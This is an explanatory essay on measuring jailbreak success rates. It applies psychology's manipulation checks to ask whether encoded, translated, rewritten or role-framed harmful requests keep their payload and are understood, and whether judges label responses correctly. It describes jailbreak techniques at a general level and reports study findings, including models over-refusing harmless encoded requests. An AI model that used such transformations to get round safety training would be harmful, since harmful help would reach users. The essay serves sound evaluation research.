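# Manipulation checks for jailbreak studies: what a transformed prompt's success or failure shows

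## What does a jailbreak success rate claim, and how can it mislead?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks take a plainly worded harmful request and encode it, translate it, rewrite it, set it inside a role or a story, or surround it with added text. Researchers usually test such a change by applying it to a list of harmful requests, sending the changed requests to a model, and reporting the share that got a harmful answer, called the attack success rate (ASR).

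A jailbreak study that transforms prompts resembles an experiment, with the change of form as the treatment and compliance as the outcome. Psychologists often add a manipulation check to their experiments, a separate measurement of whether the treatment changed what they meant it to change. Jailbreak studies need one too, because the attack success rate (ASR) can be high even if a translated request lost its harmful part or the model misread it and answered a different question.

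### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then teach it to refuse, most simply by fine-tuning, which means further training on example conversations. The model learns to imitate examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. These examples can work even when they are a small share of the total. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

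Most developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for outputs that human annotators rate highly, and adversarial training, in which they construct jailbreaks and train the model to handle them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers need specific examples of failure to train against, and attackers keep finding new failures. The report adds that many leading models now resist most of the older attack methods, and that the success rates developers report have been falling but remain relatively high.

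Refusals learned this way can depend heavily on wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's o3 model for identical technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic. The model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that training on refusal statements pushed models to rely on superficial cues and refuse even harmless questions if they contained risky-sounding words.

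OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 on the safety of its output. Each response is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two, so a model can score well by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous specifics. This is probably a better way to train a model, but it makes jailbreaks harder to measure, because a response can contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful.

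### From a list of requests to a percentage

A study begins with base requests, the harmful requests as they stand in a test set. It applies a transformation to each one. The harmful request as carried inside the transformed prompt is the payload. The model responds, and a judge (a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another model) decides whether the response counts as a success. With one attempt per request, and in notation adapted from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the reported figure is

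$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of base requests, $P_i$ is the $i$-th request, and $\tau$ is the transformation, so the model receives the prompt $\tau(P_i)$. $L$ is the model with its settings, and $L(\tau(P_i))$ is its response. The judge $J$ takes the base request and the response and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Many studies allow several attempts per request and count the request as successful if any attempt works, which can raise the success rate even when the transformation does nothing.

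The formula has no term for whether $\tau(P_i)$ preserves the request in $P_i$, or whether the model understood $\tau(P_i)$. A good judge may detect the effects of a changed or misunderstood request in the response, but a check against a list of refusal phrases doesn't use $P_i$ at all.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a success rate can depend on the judge. The study had an ordinary set-up, with 50 harmful requests, three small open models, eight kinds of attack and three judges. For translation into languages with little training data, the success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model, they found that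 31 had merely translated the request back into English, apparently because the model had treated translation as the task.

### Three claims behind one number

Suppose a study reports an ASR of 60% for some encoding. Readers tend to draw three conclusions from it, often without noticing that they have moved from one to the next:

- The judge marked 60% of these responses as successes.
- The encoding makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.
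- The model is unsafe.

A jailbreak success rate by itself describes only the tests that produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to the results of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, and calling it superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure or whether others, such as side effects, matter too.

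Statisticians separate an estimate, the number a study computes, from the estimand, the quantity that the number is supposed to estimate. The ASR is an estimate. For a one-attempt study the estimand is a probability:

$$\alpha_\tau = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P)=1\,\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the whole range of harmful requests that the test set is meant to represent, and $s$ is the true criterion of success, the verdict that an ideal expert would give. Researchers generally can't observe $s$ directly, so they use the judge $J$ in its place, and they use a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$. Running more requests reduces the random error in the ASR, but if the judge systematically scores fluent nonsense as harmful help, a larger sample won't correct that error.

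The claim that the encoding raises compliance is about a difference, $\alpha_\tau - \alpha_I$, where $I$ leaves the request unchanged. An ASR of 60% on its own gives information about only the first term. Even a measured difference can mislead if there is a confound, meaning something else that varies with the treatment and could explain the result. For example, encoding a request disguises it but also makes it harder to read.

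Calling the model unsafe is a still stronger claim, because it also requires the requests to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier study whose 160 supposedly harmful requests had "succeeded" 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, without any transformation. They looked at the ten requests about political activities and found that complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Compliance with a permitted request is a poor measure of danger. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a treatment or measure represents the concept that researchers say it represents.

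### What has to hold between the request and the label

The causal claim, that the transformation got the model to give harmful help it would otherwise have withheld, depends on a chain of events:

1. The payload survives the transformation.
2. The model reads it correctly.
3. The model registers that the request is harmful, or fails to.
4. It refuses or answers.
5. The answer, if there is one, contains what the base request asked for.
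6. The judge labels the response correctly.

A break can produce a false success, in which the judge counts a response that doesn't provide what the base request asked for. It can also produce false resistance, in which readers credit safety training for a failed attempt even though the model didn't understand the request or couldn't answer it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* that disguising a request can corrupt its meaning, or payload. In one of their cases, the base request concerned physical assault but the response discussed assault on the internet. Earlier evaluation methods would count that as a success because the text was harmful. It is hard to tell from the response alone whether the disguise or the model introduced the drift, which is a reason to inspect the transformed prompt separately (a payload check). A transformation can also garble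 the payload so badly that no reader could recover it. The attempt then fails, but this doesn't show how the model treats the base request.

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small open models on 300 harmful requests, in plain text and in six altered forms, and labeled misreadings as a separate category. The models complied harmfully with 343 of the 1,500 plain prompts. When the same 343 cases were repeated in encoded form, harmful compliance fell to zero, but 299 of the responses were comprehension failures, 34 were safe responses, and 10 were too unclear to classify. A study that recorded only compliance would have made this drop look like a success for safety training. The figure of 299 may be somewhat high, since the automated judge labeled encoded cases as misreadings more readily than the human checker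 did, but only a very large correction would change the conclusion that most of the responses were misreadings.

When a model misreads a transformed prompt, the error can raise or lower the measured success rate, depending on the judge. One of Maddula's models responded that it had decoded a request about attacking a database, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce. A judge that looks for harmful content counts this as a failed jailbreak and credits the model with resisting, while one that looks for refusal phrases finds none and counts it as a success.

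Difficult formats can still work as jailbreaks. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that take spoken input, using speech that switches between languages. The models' compliance with matched harmless requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, so they understood less. Yet the jailbreak success rate rose from 16.39% to 20.92%, under a judge that required harmful content on the right topic. Poorer comprehension should have lowered that rate, so it cannot account for the rise.

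A model's refusal of a harmful request is weak evidence that it recognised the harm. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four models harmful requests and harmless ones on the same themes. In plain text, one model refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were in an encoding it could mostly read, it refused 99% of both. A researcher who sent only harmful requests would credit the model with recognising harm 99% of the time, even though it refused harmless requests just as often. A developer might still accept those refusals, since few legitimate users write in code, and the paper takes no position on this.

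Compliance is also ambiguous, because the disguise may have hidden the harm or the model may have registered the harm and answered anyway. *HARC* (2026) reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately, and hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal representation while the harmfulness representation may remain. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three code-writing models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning on harmful examples. The models overwhelmingly complied with harmful requests, yet simple classifiers reading their internal states could still tell those requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. This shows that a model can stop refusing while still representing harm, but it doesn't show that a transformed prompt has this effect. A harmful answer is a real success in either case. If the disguise instead leads the model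 to read the request as innocent, the answer will tend to fit that reading, and counting it produces a false success.

Refusing and answering are less distinct than they sound. A model trained like GPT-5 may reply at length with general information but withhold the important details, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases will count that reply as a successful jailbreak. A curt "I can't help with that" may also come from a model that could not understand the prompt. Maddula deliberately counts short refusals as safe responses, but acknowledges that they do not show whether the model recovered the full request.

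A jailbreak success rate can mislead by counting responses that are cooperative and fluent but wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked the individual steps of responses labelled successful in four earlier benchmarks. On three of them, they reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid. Poor answers can also make a model look falsely resistant. If a model lacks the knowledge to help, a strict judge will fail its vague reply, and readers may attribute the failure to safety training.

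The judges that label responses as successes or failures make errors. Liu and colleagues found by manual analysis that a widely used method based on GPT-4 overstated attack success by 27% on average. Judges also use different definitions of success, so two can disagree without either being wrong. The judge in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) is instructed to count incorrect or incomplete attempts as successes as long as the model takes on the task, which suits a study of whether a model is willing to help. Wu and colleagues require correct, usable steps, which suits a study of how much help an attacker would get. It makes little sense to compare success rates measured under these two definitions.

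### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how several breaks can add up in one result. A researcher transforms 100 harmful requests and sends each to a model once. The judge counts every response without a refusal as a success.

| What happened | Requests | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| The transformation softened the request, and the model answered the softer version | 15 | Success |
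| The model misread the request and answered something else | 20 | Success |
| The model understood the request and gave the harmful help | 25 | Success |
| The model understood the request and refused | 25 | Failure |
| The model could not make sense of the prompt and said it could not help | 15 | Failure |

The study reports 60% success, but 35 of the 60 successes are false, so the attacker got what the base request asked for only 25 times. The model understood a harmful request and refused it in 25 cases, not the 40 a reader might infer from the success rate, because the other 15 failures are false resistance.

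So the headline figure is more than double the true rate of harmful help. That alone doesn't show that the model is safer than it looked, because the request arrived intact and the model understood it in only 50 cases, and it complied in half of those. An attacker deciding whether to use this transformation would want to know the 25% success rate across all 100 requests. A developer interested in how often the model refuses requests it has understood would use the 50% rate, with some caution, because the 50 requests that got through may differ from the 50 that did not.

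None of these figures measures the effect of the transformation. Suppose the same model, given the 100 base requests in plain words, provides the harmful help 30 times. Then the transformation has lowered real compliance from 30 to 25, even though the reported success rate is 60%. If the plain requests had worked only 5 times, the increase to 25 would be a large effect.

The reported rate can also move the wrong way when the model changes. If a newer version reads every prompt correctly, the 15 softened requests still count as successes. Of the 35 prompts that the older version misread or could not follow, the new one might comply with 17 and refuse 18. The judge would then record 15 + 25 + 17 = 57 successes, down from 60, and the developer might reasonably report a small improvement in safety, even though the number of real harmful answers had risen from 25 to 42.

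## How do psychologists check that a treatment worked as intended?

Psychologists often study the effects of something they can't set directly. An experimenter studying anxiety, for example, can't raise it by a chosen amount, so they put volunteers in a situation that should make most people anxious, such as watching a frightening film. This can fail if the volunteers find the film silly. In 1953, in one of the first articles on laboratory experiments as a research method, the social psychologist Leon Festinger warned that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a treatment will succeed, and advised researchers to check (warning quoted in Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018, *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*).

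They also describe Stanley Schachter's experiments from the 1950s on whether anxious people seek company. A stern experimenter in a white lab coat told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. The participants rated their anxiety, which was the manipulation check, and then said whether they would rather wait alone or with others. The threat raised anxiety in the first experiment, but not significantly overall in the follow-ups. In some of the follow-ups, Schachter regrouped the participants by their reported anxiety, and the link between anxiety and wanting company became statistically significant when it hadn't been before.

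This regrouping meant that the result was only a correlation, because Schachter had randomly assigned the threat but not the anxiety ratings. People who readily admit to being anxious may also readily admit to wanting company. Still, without the ratings, Schachter would have seen no clear effect of the threat and might have dropped a hypothesis that the experiment had barely tested.

### What a check can measure

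Psychologists use manipulation checks in three main ways. An attention check measures whether participants noticed the treatment. A check of the intended state measures whether the treatment produced that state, such as anxiety, anger or trust. A check of a mediating process helps test a theory of why the treatment works. For example, a researcher who suspects that attractive speakers are more persuasive because they seem more intelligent can measure how intelligent they seem and see whether this accounts for the difference in persuasion.

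Attention matters most when the treatment is a few words of text. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, devised a survey question that appears to ask about sports, but a paragraph of instructions tells the reader to ignore the list of sports and click on the title instead. Anyone who ticks a sport probably hasn't read the instructions. In the first main experiment, 46% of the 213 participants failed the check, compared with 14% of students who filled in a paper version under supervision.

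That experiment included a well-known question about prices. Participants imagined sitting on a hot beach and named the most they would pay for a can of soda, which a companion would buy from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort. Across all participants, where the soda came from made no significant difference. Those who passed the check would pay $3.04 on average for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed would pay $2.43 for the resort's and $3.05 for the store's, but this reversed difference was not significant.

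Oppenheimer and colleagues didn't establish that the wording affected only the people who read it. When they tested directly whether its effect differed between those who passed the check and those who failed, the difference was not significant (p = 0.125), probably because the answers of those who failed were so scattered. In their second experiment, which provides better evidence, they put the check at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. At first 50 of the 144 participants failed, but these 50 went on to value the resort's soda at $3.23 and the store's at $2.13, much like everyone else. So the people who skipped the instructions were probably not a different kind of person, and the researchers didn't have to exclude them.

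Mediating processes are harder to check. The usual analysis fits two equations, in which $X$ is the treatment, $M$ is the measured state and $Y$ is the outcome:

$$M = i_M + aX + e_M \qquad\qquad Y = i_Y + c'X + bM + e_Y$$

The $i$ terms are constants and the $e$ terms are random error. The product $ab$ estimates how much of the treatment's effect passes through the state, and $c'$ estimates the rest. Some psychologists recommend this analysis for ordinary manipulation checks too. But the experimenter assigns $X$ at random, not $M$, so $b$ has the same weakness as Schachter's regrouping.

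The analysis also becomes less reliable as the treatment and the check improve. If the treatment works on nearly everyone and the check measures the state accurately, $X$ and $M$ contain almost the same information, and the regression can't separate their effects. A correlation of 0.9 between them makes the variance of the estimate of $b$ about five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated ($1/(1-0.9^2) \approx 5.3$). Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, simulated experiments with 100 participants each and found unstable estimates under these conditions. The analysis was more informative when the check was accurate but people given the same treatment still differed in the state.

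### Moving the intended state and no other

A treatment can produce other states besides the one the researcher intended. For example, a sad film may also make viewers hostile towards the experimenter who showed it. A thorough check therefore has a convergent part, which measures whether the treatment changed the intended state, and a discriminant part, which measures whether it left rival states unchanged. The terms come from psychological testing, where Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test should agree with other measures of the same trait and not agree too closely with measures of different traits.

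Perdue and Summers (1986), in *Checking the success of manipulations in marketing experiments*, used the term "confounding checks" for tests of what else a treatment might have changed. They reviewed 34 experiments published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* over a decade. Most of the researchers seemed familiar with manipulation checks, but few had systematically looked for confounds.

Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, give an example of why the discriminant part matters. In some experiments, people became more politically conservative after researchers reminded them of death. Thoughts of death may have caused the shift, but so may a sense that something is incomplete, which a reminder of death may also create. Merely interrupting people in the middle of a task may produce a similar shift. A check that found participants thinking about death would fit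 both explanations.

Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Let $H$ be the favored explanation, $R$ the rival, and $D$ everything the researcher observed, including the result of the check:

$$\frac{p(H\mid D)}{p(R\mid D)} = \frac{p(H)}{p(R)}\times\frac{p(D\mid H)}{p(D\mid R)}$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the researcher initially considers the two explanations equally likely, and that each gives an 80% chance of seeing both a conservative shift and more thoughts of death. The last ratio is then 1, so these results don't favor either explanation. Now suppose the researcher also measures the sense of incompleteness and finds that the treatment didn't change it. If the whole set of results had a 60% chance under $H$ and a 10% chance under $R$, the odds go from 1:1 to 6:1 in favor of $H$. A check helps distinguish explanations to the extent that they predict different results for it.

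### How often researchers check

In *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) surveyed 101 researchers at a conference in Geneva, and 78% said that a well-designed laboratory experiment in social psychology needs a manipulation check.

Published work falls well short of this. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 empirical papers published in five psychology journals between January 2015 and February 2016 and found at least one manipulation check in 204 of them (33%). The share ranged from 15% in *Psychological Science* to 63% in the attitudes and social cognition section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Of the 204 papers, 180 used a verbal check and never varied its position in the procedure, so it was impossible to tell whether the position affected the results.

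In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko looked at individual treatments instead of papers, coding 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Researchers had invented the vast majority of them for the study at hand without first validating them. Only about a third came with a manipulation check, according to *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, and most of the checks were a single question that asked participants about their own state. Roughly 42% of the manipulations had no evidence of validity beyond looking suitable. Chester explained in *An untested foundation?*, an article from the researchers' university, VCU, that the validity of these treatments is unknown. The experiments that used them aren't necessarily wrong.

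Researchers check even less often whether a treatment changed a psychological state other than the intended one. Fiedler and colleagues coded 175 studies from 2018, all from the journal section where checks had been most common. Of these, 143 were experiments, and half of those had some kind of check, but only about 5% of all 175 studies tried to rule out unintended effects. Some checks only tested whether participants remembered the instructions. A similar problem can arise when researchers ask people to recall a time when they lacked control and then ask how much control they had. The answers may show that people recalled the right sort of event, but not that they feel powerless now.

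### The case against manipulation checks

A check can act as a treatment. In one experiment that Hauser and colleagues describe, making people feel sorrow lowered their satisfaction with life, but the effect disappeared if the researchers first asked them about their feelings. The question apparently led people to attribute the sorrow to its cause rather than to their lives. Checks can also create effects. Ulrich Kühnen found that how easily people recalled something influenced their later judgments only if they had first rated how easy it was. Attention checks can also change how people think. People who had just passed a trick question spent longer on a reasoning task and answered it more reflectively.

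It can be hard to tell whether a check interfered with an experiment. In a famous experiment, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. In 2016, researchers at many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, but they had used a video camera to check that participants held the pen correctly. Another team then ran the experiment with and without a camera, and the effect appeared only without it. However, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the camera caused the earlier failure.

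Moving the check to the end protects the outcome but weakens the check. An angry participant who has just punished someone may no longer be angry. A participant who was never angry may notice having punished someone and infer anger from that. The cleanest solution is to run four groups, with and without the treatment and with and without the check. If $\bar Y$ is a group's average outcome, the researcher can calculate

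$$\big(\bar Y_{\text{treatment, check}}-\bar Y_{\text{no treatment, check}}\big)-\big(\bar Y_{\text{treatment, no check}}-\bar Y_{\text{no treatment, no check}}\big)$$

If this is close to zero, the check didn't noticeably change the effect of the treatment. The design needs about twice as many participants, and psychologists very rarely use it.

Another objection to manipulation checks would apply even if they never disturbed an experiment. Harold Sigall and Judson Mills argued in 1998 that a passed check doesn't exclude rival explanations, and Fayant and colleagues, who include Sigall, restate the argument. Suppose that students find a speaker more persuasive if she says she is fully committed to student activities, and the researcher thinks this is because they like her more. Her commitment may also give her higher status or put the students in a better mood. If they rate her as more likeable,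 then liking, status or mood could still explain why they were persuaded. If they don't, the scale may have measured liking poorly. And if there were no plausible rival explanation, the check would be unnecessary.

Sigall and Mills allowed one exception, for experiments in which the treatment has no effect on the outcome. A passed check then suggests that the treatment changed the intended state and that the hypothesis may be wrong. Fayant and colleagues think this benefit is small, because the rating might reflect something that merely accompanies the intended state. They also worry that a passed check makes researchers overconfident and less inclined to test the hypothesis in other ways.

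Their own evidence for that worry is weak. They asked the researchers in their survey to judge a summary of an experiment, and told half of them that the experiment had included a successful check. That half was slightly more confident in the conclusion (5.12 against 4.53 on a ten-point scale), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). A clearer result suggests that researchers expect more of a check when it is missing than when it is present. Among those whose summary had no check, 71% said that adding one would allow the researcher to draw the conclusion, but only 40% of those whose summary had a check thought that it did.

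Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, calls manipulation checks "at best uninformative". Testing a causal hypothesis requires a treatment that changes only the intended state, and Gruijters thinks a positive check does not strengthen the causal explanation and may lead to a weaker test of it. Gruijters would prefer that researchers examine how specific their treatments are, make predictions that their theory could easily get wrong, try to cast doubt on other explanations, and compare how well each explanation does. Trafimow, in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, also thinks researchers overestimate how well checks rule out alternative hypotheses, and adds that checks raise costs and can make results less general.

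### The defense, and the alternatives

Fiedler and colleagues reply that a check tests a premise the experiment depends on. The hypothesis that a change in $x$ causes a change in $y$ makes a prediction only if $x$ has changed, so if the treatment never changed $x$, the experiment hasn't tested the hypothesis, whatever happened to $y$. They think checks matter especially when an attempt to reproduce an earlier finding fails, because without a check nobody can tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the treatment was ineffective.

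They accept that a blatant question can spoil an experiment, but would improve the check instead of dropping it. A researcher can run the check in extra groups and ignore those groups' results on the main outcome, run it in a pilot study, or include it in only one of a series of experiments. They also admit that no check can rule out every side effect of a treatment, and ask only that researchers rule out the rival explanations that matter for the theory.

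On this last point I find the defense more convincing than the criticism.

Researchers can't rule out every rival explanation, but they should still test the ones they know about. Discriminant checks do this, but they are rare. Critics are largely right about the common kind of check, which asks participants a single question about their own state.

Both sides favor pilot studies, in which a separate group of people receives the treatment and answers the questions, so that the main experiment can run without interruption. Hauser and colleagues advise running the pilot shortly before the experiment and on people similar to the eventual participants, because the same film or word can mean something different 20 years later.

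Behavioral measures are another option, because participants are less likely to notice them. Response times can show whether a task was harder, and a participant who ticks the same number all the way down a page was probably not paying attention. An experiment on creativity in Fiedler and colleagues' own laboratory put some participants in a frame of mind focused on achieving gains and others in one focused on avoiding losses. To check that this had worked, the researchers looked at which related words the participants found in a puzzle. Behavior also needs interpretation, since someone who keeps their distance from a stranger may be shy rather than hostile.

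To address rival explanations more directly, Fayant and colleagues recommend producing the same mental state in several different ways. If a sad film, a sad piece of music and a sad memory all have the same effect, annoyance at the film is unlikely to explain it.

### What carries over to language models

Some of these difficulties are smaller when the participant is a language model. A person who has answered a question once will remember it, but a researcher can give a model the same request in plain words, in code and in translation, starting a new conversation each time. As long as the model keeps no memory between conversations, no run affects the next, and the researcher can compare the model's responses to different versions of the same request. Those responses can still vary by chance, so one run per condition may not be enough.

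The researcher can also run the check in a separate conversation. If the model had to restate an encoded request before answering it, it might refuse because the request now appeared in plain words. A separate conversation avoids this problem, and it works like a pilot study on a copy of the participant if the researcher uses the same model version and settings.

The drawback of a separate check is that it gives the model a different task. A model may decode a text correctly when asked to, but still misread the same text when it arrives as a request. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the model that often just translated requests back into English would have passed a check that asked for a translation, even though it had misunderstood what to do with the text. Passing a separate check shows that the model can recover the request, but not that it did so in the run that produced the answer.

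The critics' objections apply to some checks in jailbreak studies more than others. A person can do a payload check by reading the transformed prompt, which doesn't disturb the model. A comprehension check resembles an attention check, and Fayant and colleagues explicitly exempt checks of whether participants perceived the treatment from their criticism. Comprehension checks are also most useful when the treatment seems to have had no effect, as with Maddula's encoded prompts, and Sigall and Mills saw some value in checking in such cases.

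The objection about rival explanations applies fully to claims about why a transformation works. Suppose an encoding raises compliance and, in a separate check, the model rates the encoded requests as less harmful. The encoding also makes the prompts longer and stranger, and either change could have caused the compliance. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* distinguishes the effect of a treatment from the effect of the internal state it is meant to produce. In a jailbreak study, the difference $\alpha_\tau-\alpha_I$ is the effect of sending the transformed prompt instead of the plain one. The researcher needs further control conditions to find out how much of that effect comes from hiding the harm.

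Self-reports are unreliable even in people, so asking the model whether it recognized the harm is a weak check, though a simpler one. In the first experiment by Oppenheimer and colleagues, participants who failed the attention check said they were about as motivated as those who passed, but they spent an average of 153 seconds on the study, compared with 191 for the others. A model's account of its own answer is also generated text, and it may not describe the process that produced the answer. In a new conversation, the model doesn't have access to the earlier run, though its reply can show how it classifies the request when asked. Its behavior is better evidence of whether it recognized the harm while answering. For example, a researcher could test whether it refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones in the same encoding.

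## Does the transformed prompt still make the same harmful request?

A payload check compares a transformed prompt with the base request it came from. If the base request was harmless, the transformed prompt can pass the check and still contain no harmful request. Researchers should therefore first check that the base requests in the test set are harmful.

### Base requests that were never harmful

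The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined came from a study by Junjie Chu and others, who wrote ten requests for each of 16 kinds of content that large AI companies' usage policies forbid. Even without transformation, the success rate reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, such as adult content. But the adult-content requests included questions about how to use dating apps and how adult websites charge subscribers, which the policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading, so the high success rate in that category does not necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe.

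Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Most of the ten asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as write campaign material, without naming a candidate, a cause or an audience, so a model could answer "yes" without writing any. One request left out the word "political", and Llama 3 treated it as being about marketing. In the sample responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Their study had concluded that jailbreaks did especially well on political requests, with success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the audit leaves little support for that conclusion.

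The audit's verdicts are also debatable. OpenAI's policy forbade "facilitating" political campaigning as well as doing it, so even general advice might count as a violation. This is partly why seven of the ten verdicts were borderline.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, looks better on this measure. When Nguyen and colleagues sent models 50 of its requests untransformed, Llama 2 7B answered none and Vicuna 7B answered 30%, even though the judge counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success.

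A high success rate for untransformed requests is a good reason to reread them to check whether they are harmful. A low rate is weaker evidence that they are harmful, since models also refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words. A researcher could audit the requests more directly, before running any model on them, by writing down which rule a compliant answer to each would break and what that answer would have to contain. If nobody can say what the answer would contain, the request is too vague to test anything. The payload check can later use the same description as its standard.

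### What a transformation can do to a payload

| Transformation | What can happen to the payload | Most suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Characters go missing or come out wrong | Decode it and compare exactly |
| Translation | The translator drops a clause or picks a milder or wrong word | Translate it back, and ask a fluent speaker about a sample |
| Rewriting | The writer softens the request, makes it more general or replaces it | Human rating, or questions with known answers |
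| Role or story framing | A scene that merely mentions the harmful act satisfies the prompt | Human rating of what a complete answer would contain |
| Added text | The request survives word for word, but the text around it changes what it asks for | Search for the request, then read the whole prompt |

Rewriting is especially risky when the writer is a model trained to avoid harm, since it may tone the request down. In one attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the target model rewrote the requests itself. With Qwen3 as the target, the success rate was 100% under the judge that looked for refusal phrases and 4% under the judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Either softened requests or vague answers to intact requests would produce this pattern. Someone would have to read the rewritten prompts to tell which occurred.

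Translation errors are hard to trace. Nguyen and colleagues machine-translated requests into four languages, including Zulu and Guarani, and translated the responses back into English. One request was for a letter that would ruin someone's reputation with false accusations, but the response, after translation back, was a garbled sentence about falsely accusing someone *of* ruining a reputation. The change could have come from the translation out of English, the model or the translation back.

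Some attacks apply several transformations in a row, and small losses add up. If each of three steps preserves the request 90% of the time, independently of the others, the final prompt preserves it only about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). Researchers should therefore check the final prompt that the model receives.

### Decoding and translating back

An encoding is reversible if some procedure $\tau^{-1}$ recovers the original text exactly:

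$$\tau^{-1}(\tau(P)) = P$$

The researcher cuts the encoded part out of the finished prompt, decodes it with a separate program, and compares the result with the base request character by character. If the encoding discards capitals or punctuation, the researcher first removes them from the base request too. This check takes almost no effort and catches every lost or altered character. It matters most when a language model did the encoding, because models make mistakes that a program wouldn't.

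An exact match covers only the encoded text, not the instructions around it. An instruction to summarize the text or comment on its grammar would change the request completely, even with every encoded character intact. The match also doesn't show whether the target model can decode the text, which requires a comprehension check.

A translation has no exact inverse, because many sentences in one language can correspond to the same sentence in another. Researchers usually use back-translation instead, in which a second translator who hasn't seen the base request translates the prompt back into the original language. The researcher then compares the meaning of the result with that of the base request. This catches dropped clauses and badly wrong words.

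Back-translation can miss an error that the second translator repairs. Suppose the outward translation replaces a harmful verb with a vague one. The second translator may restore the harmful verb from context, making the prompt look intact. The check can also raise a false alarm when only the return translation is wrong. A fluent speaker can settle such cases, but translation jailbreaks tend to use languages with little training data, and fluent speakers of those may be hard to find.

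### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Researchers working on adversarial text met the same problem before anyone studied chatbot jailbreaks. They made small edits to a text, such as replacing a word with a synonym, to make a model misclassify or mistranslate it. Such an edit exposes a fault only if the correct output stays the same. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". This edit changes the meaning, so a correct translation would change too.

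Two people independently rated each pair of sentences from 0 to 5, and a third decided when they disagreed. A 1 means the sentences share a topic but differ in meaning, a 3 means they share the key information but differ in details, and a 4 or 5 means they have essentially the same meaning.

The wording of the question put to raters also matters. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier studies for often asking only whether two texts were similar, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the passing mark.

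Two published attacks that were supposed to preserve meaning scored 3.28 and 2.70 on average. In one film review, "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which seems correct for the altered review.

Morris and colleagues then made one of the attacks reject edits that changed the text too much, and added a grammar check. The average rating rose to about 4, and the success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on a set of business reviews. Removing the grammar check made almost no difference, so the limits on meaning caused most of the fall. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict limits also block some harmless edits.

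The same study shows how loose checking can distort a comparison between attacks. One of the two attacks had a higher reported success rate, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same limits on changes in meaning to both, the other did slightly better, at 12.0% against 10.6%. The apparent advantage had come from looser limits. One jailbreak could likewise appear more successful than another because it softens more of its requests.

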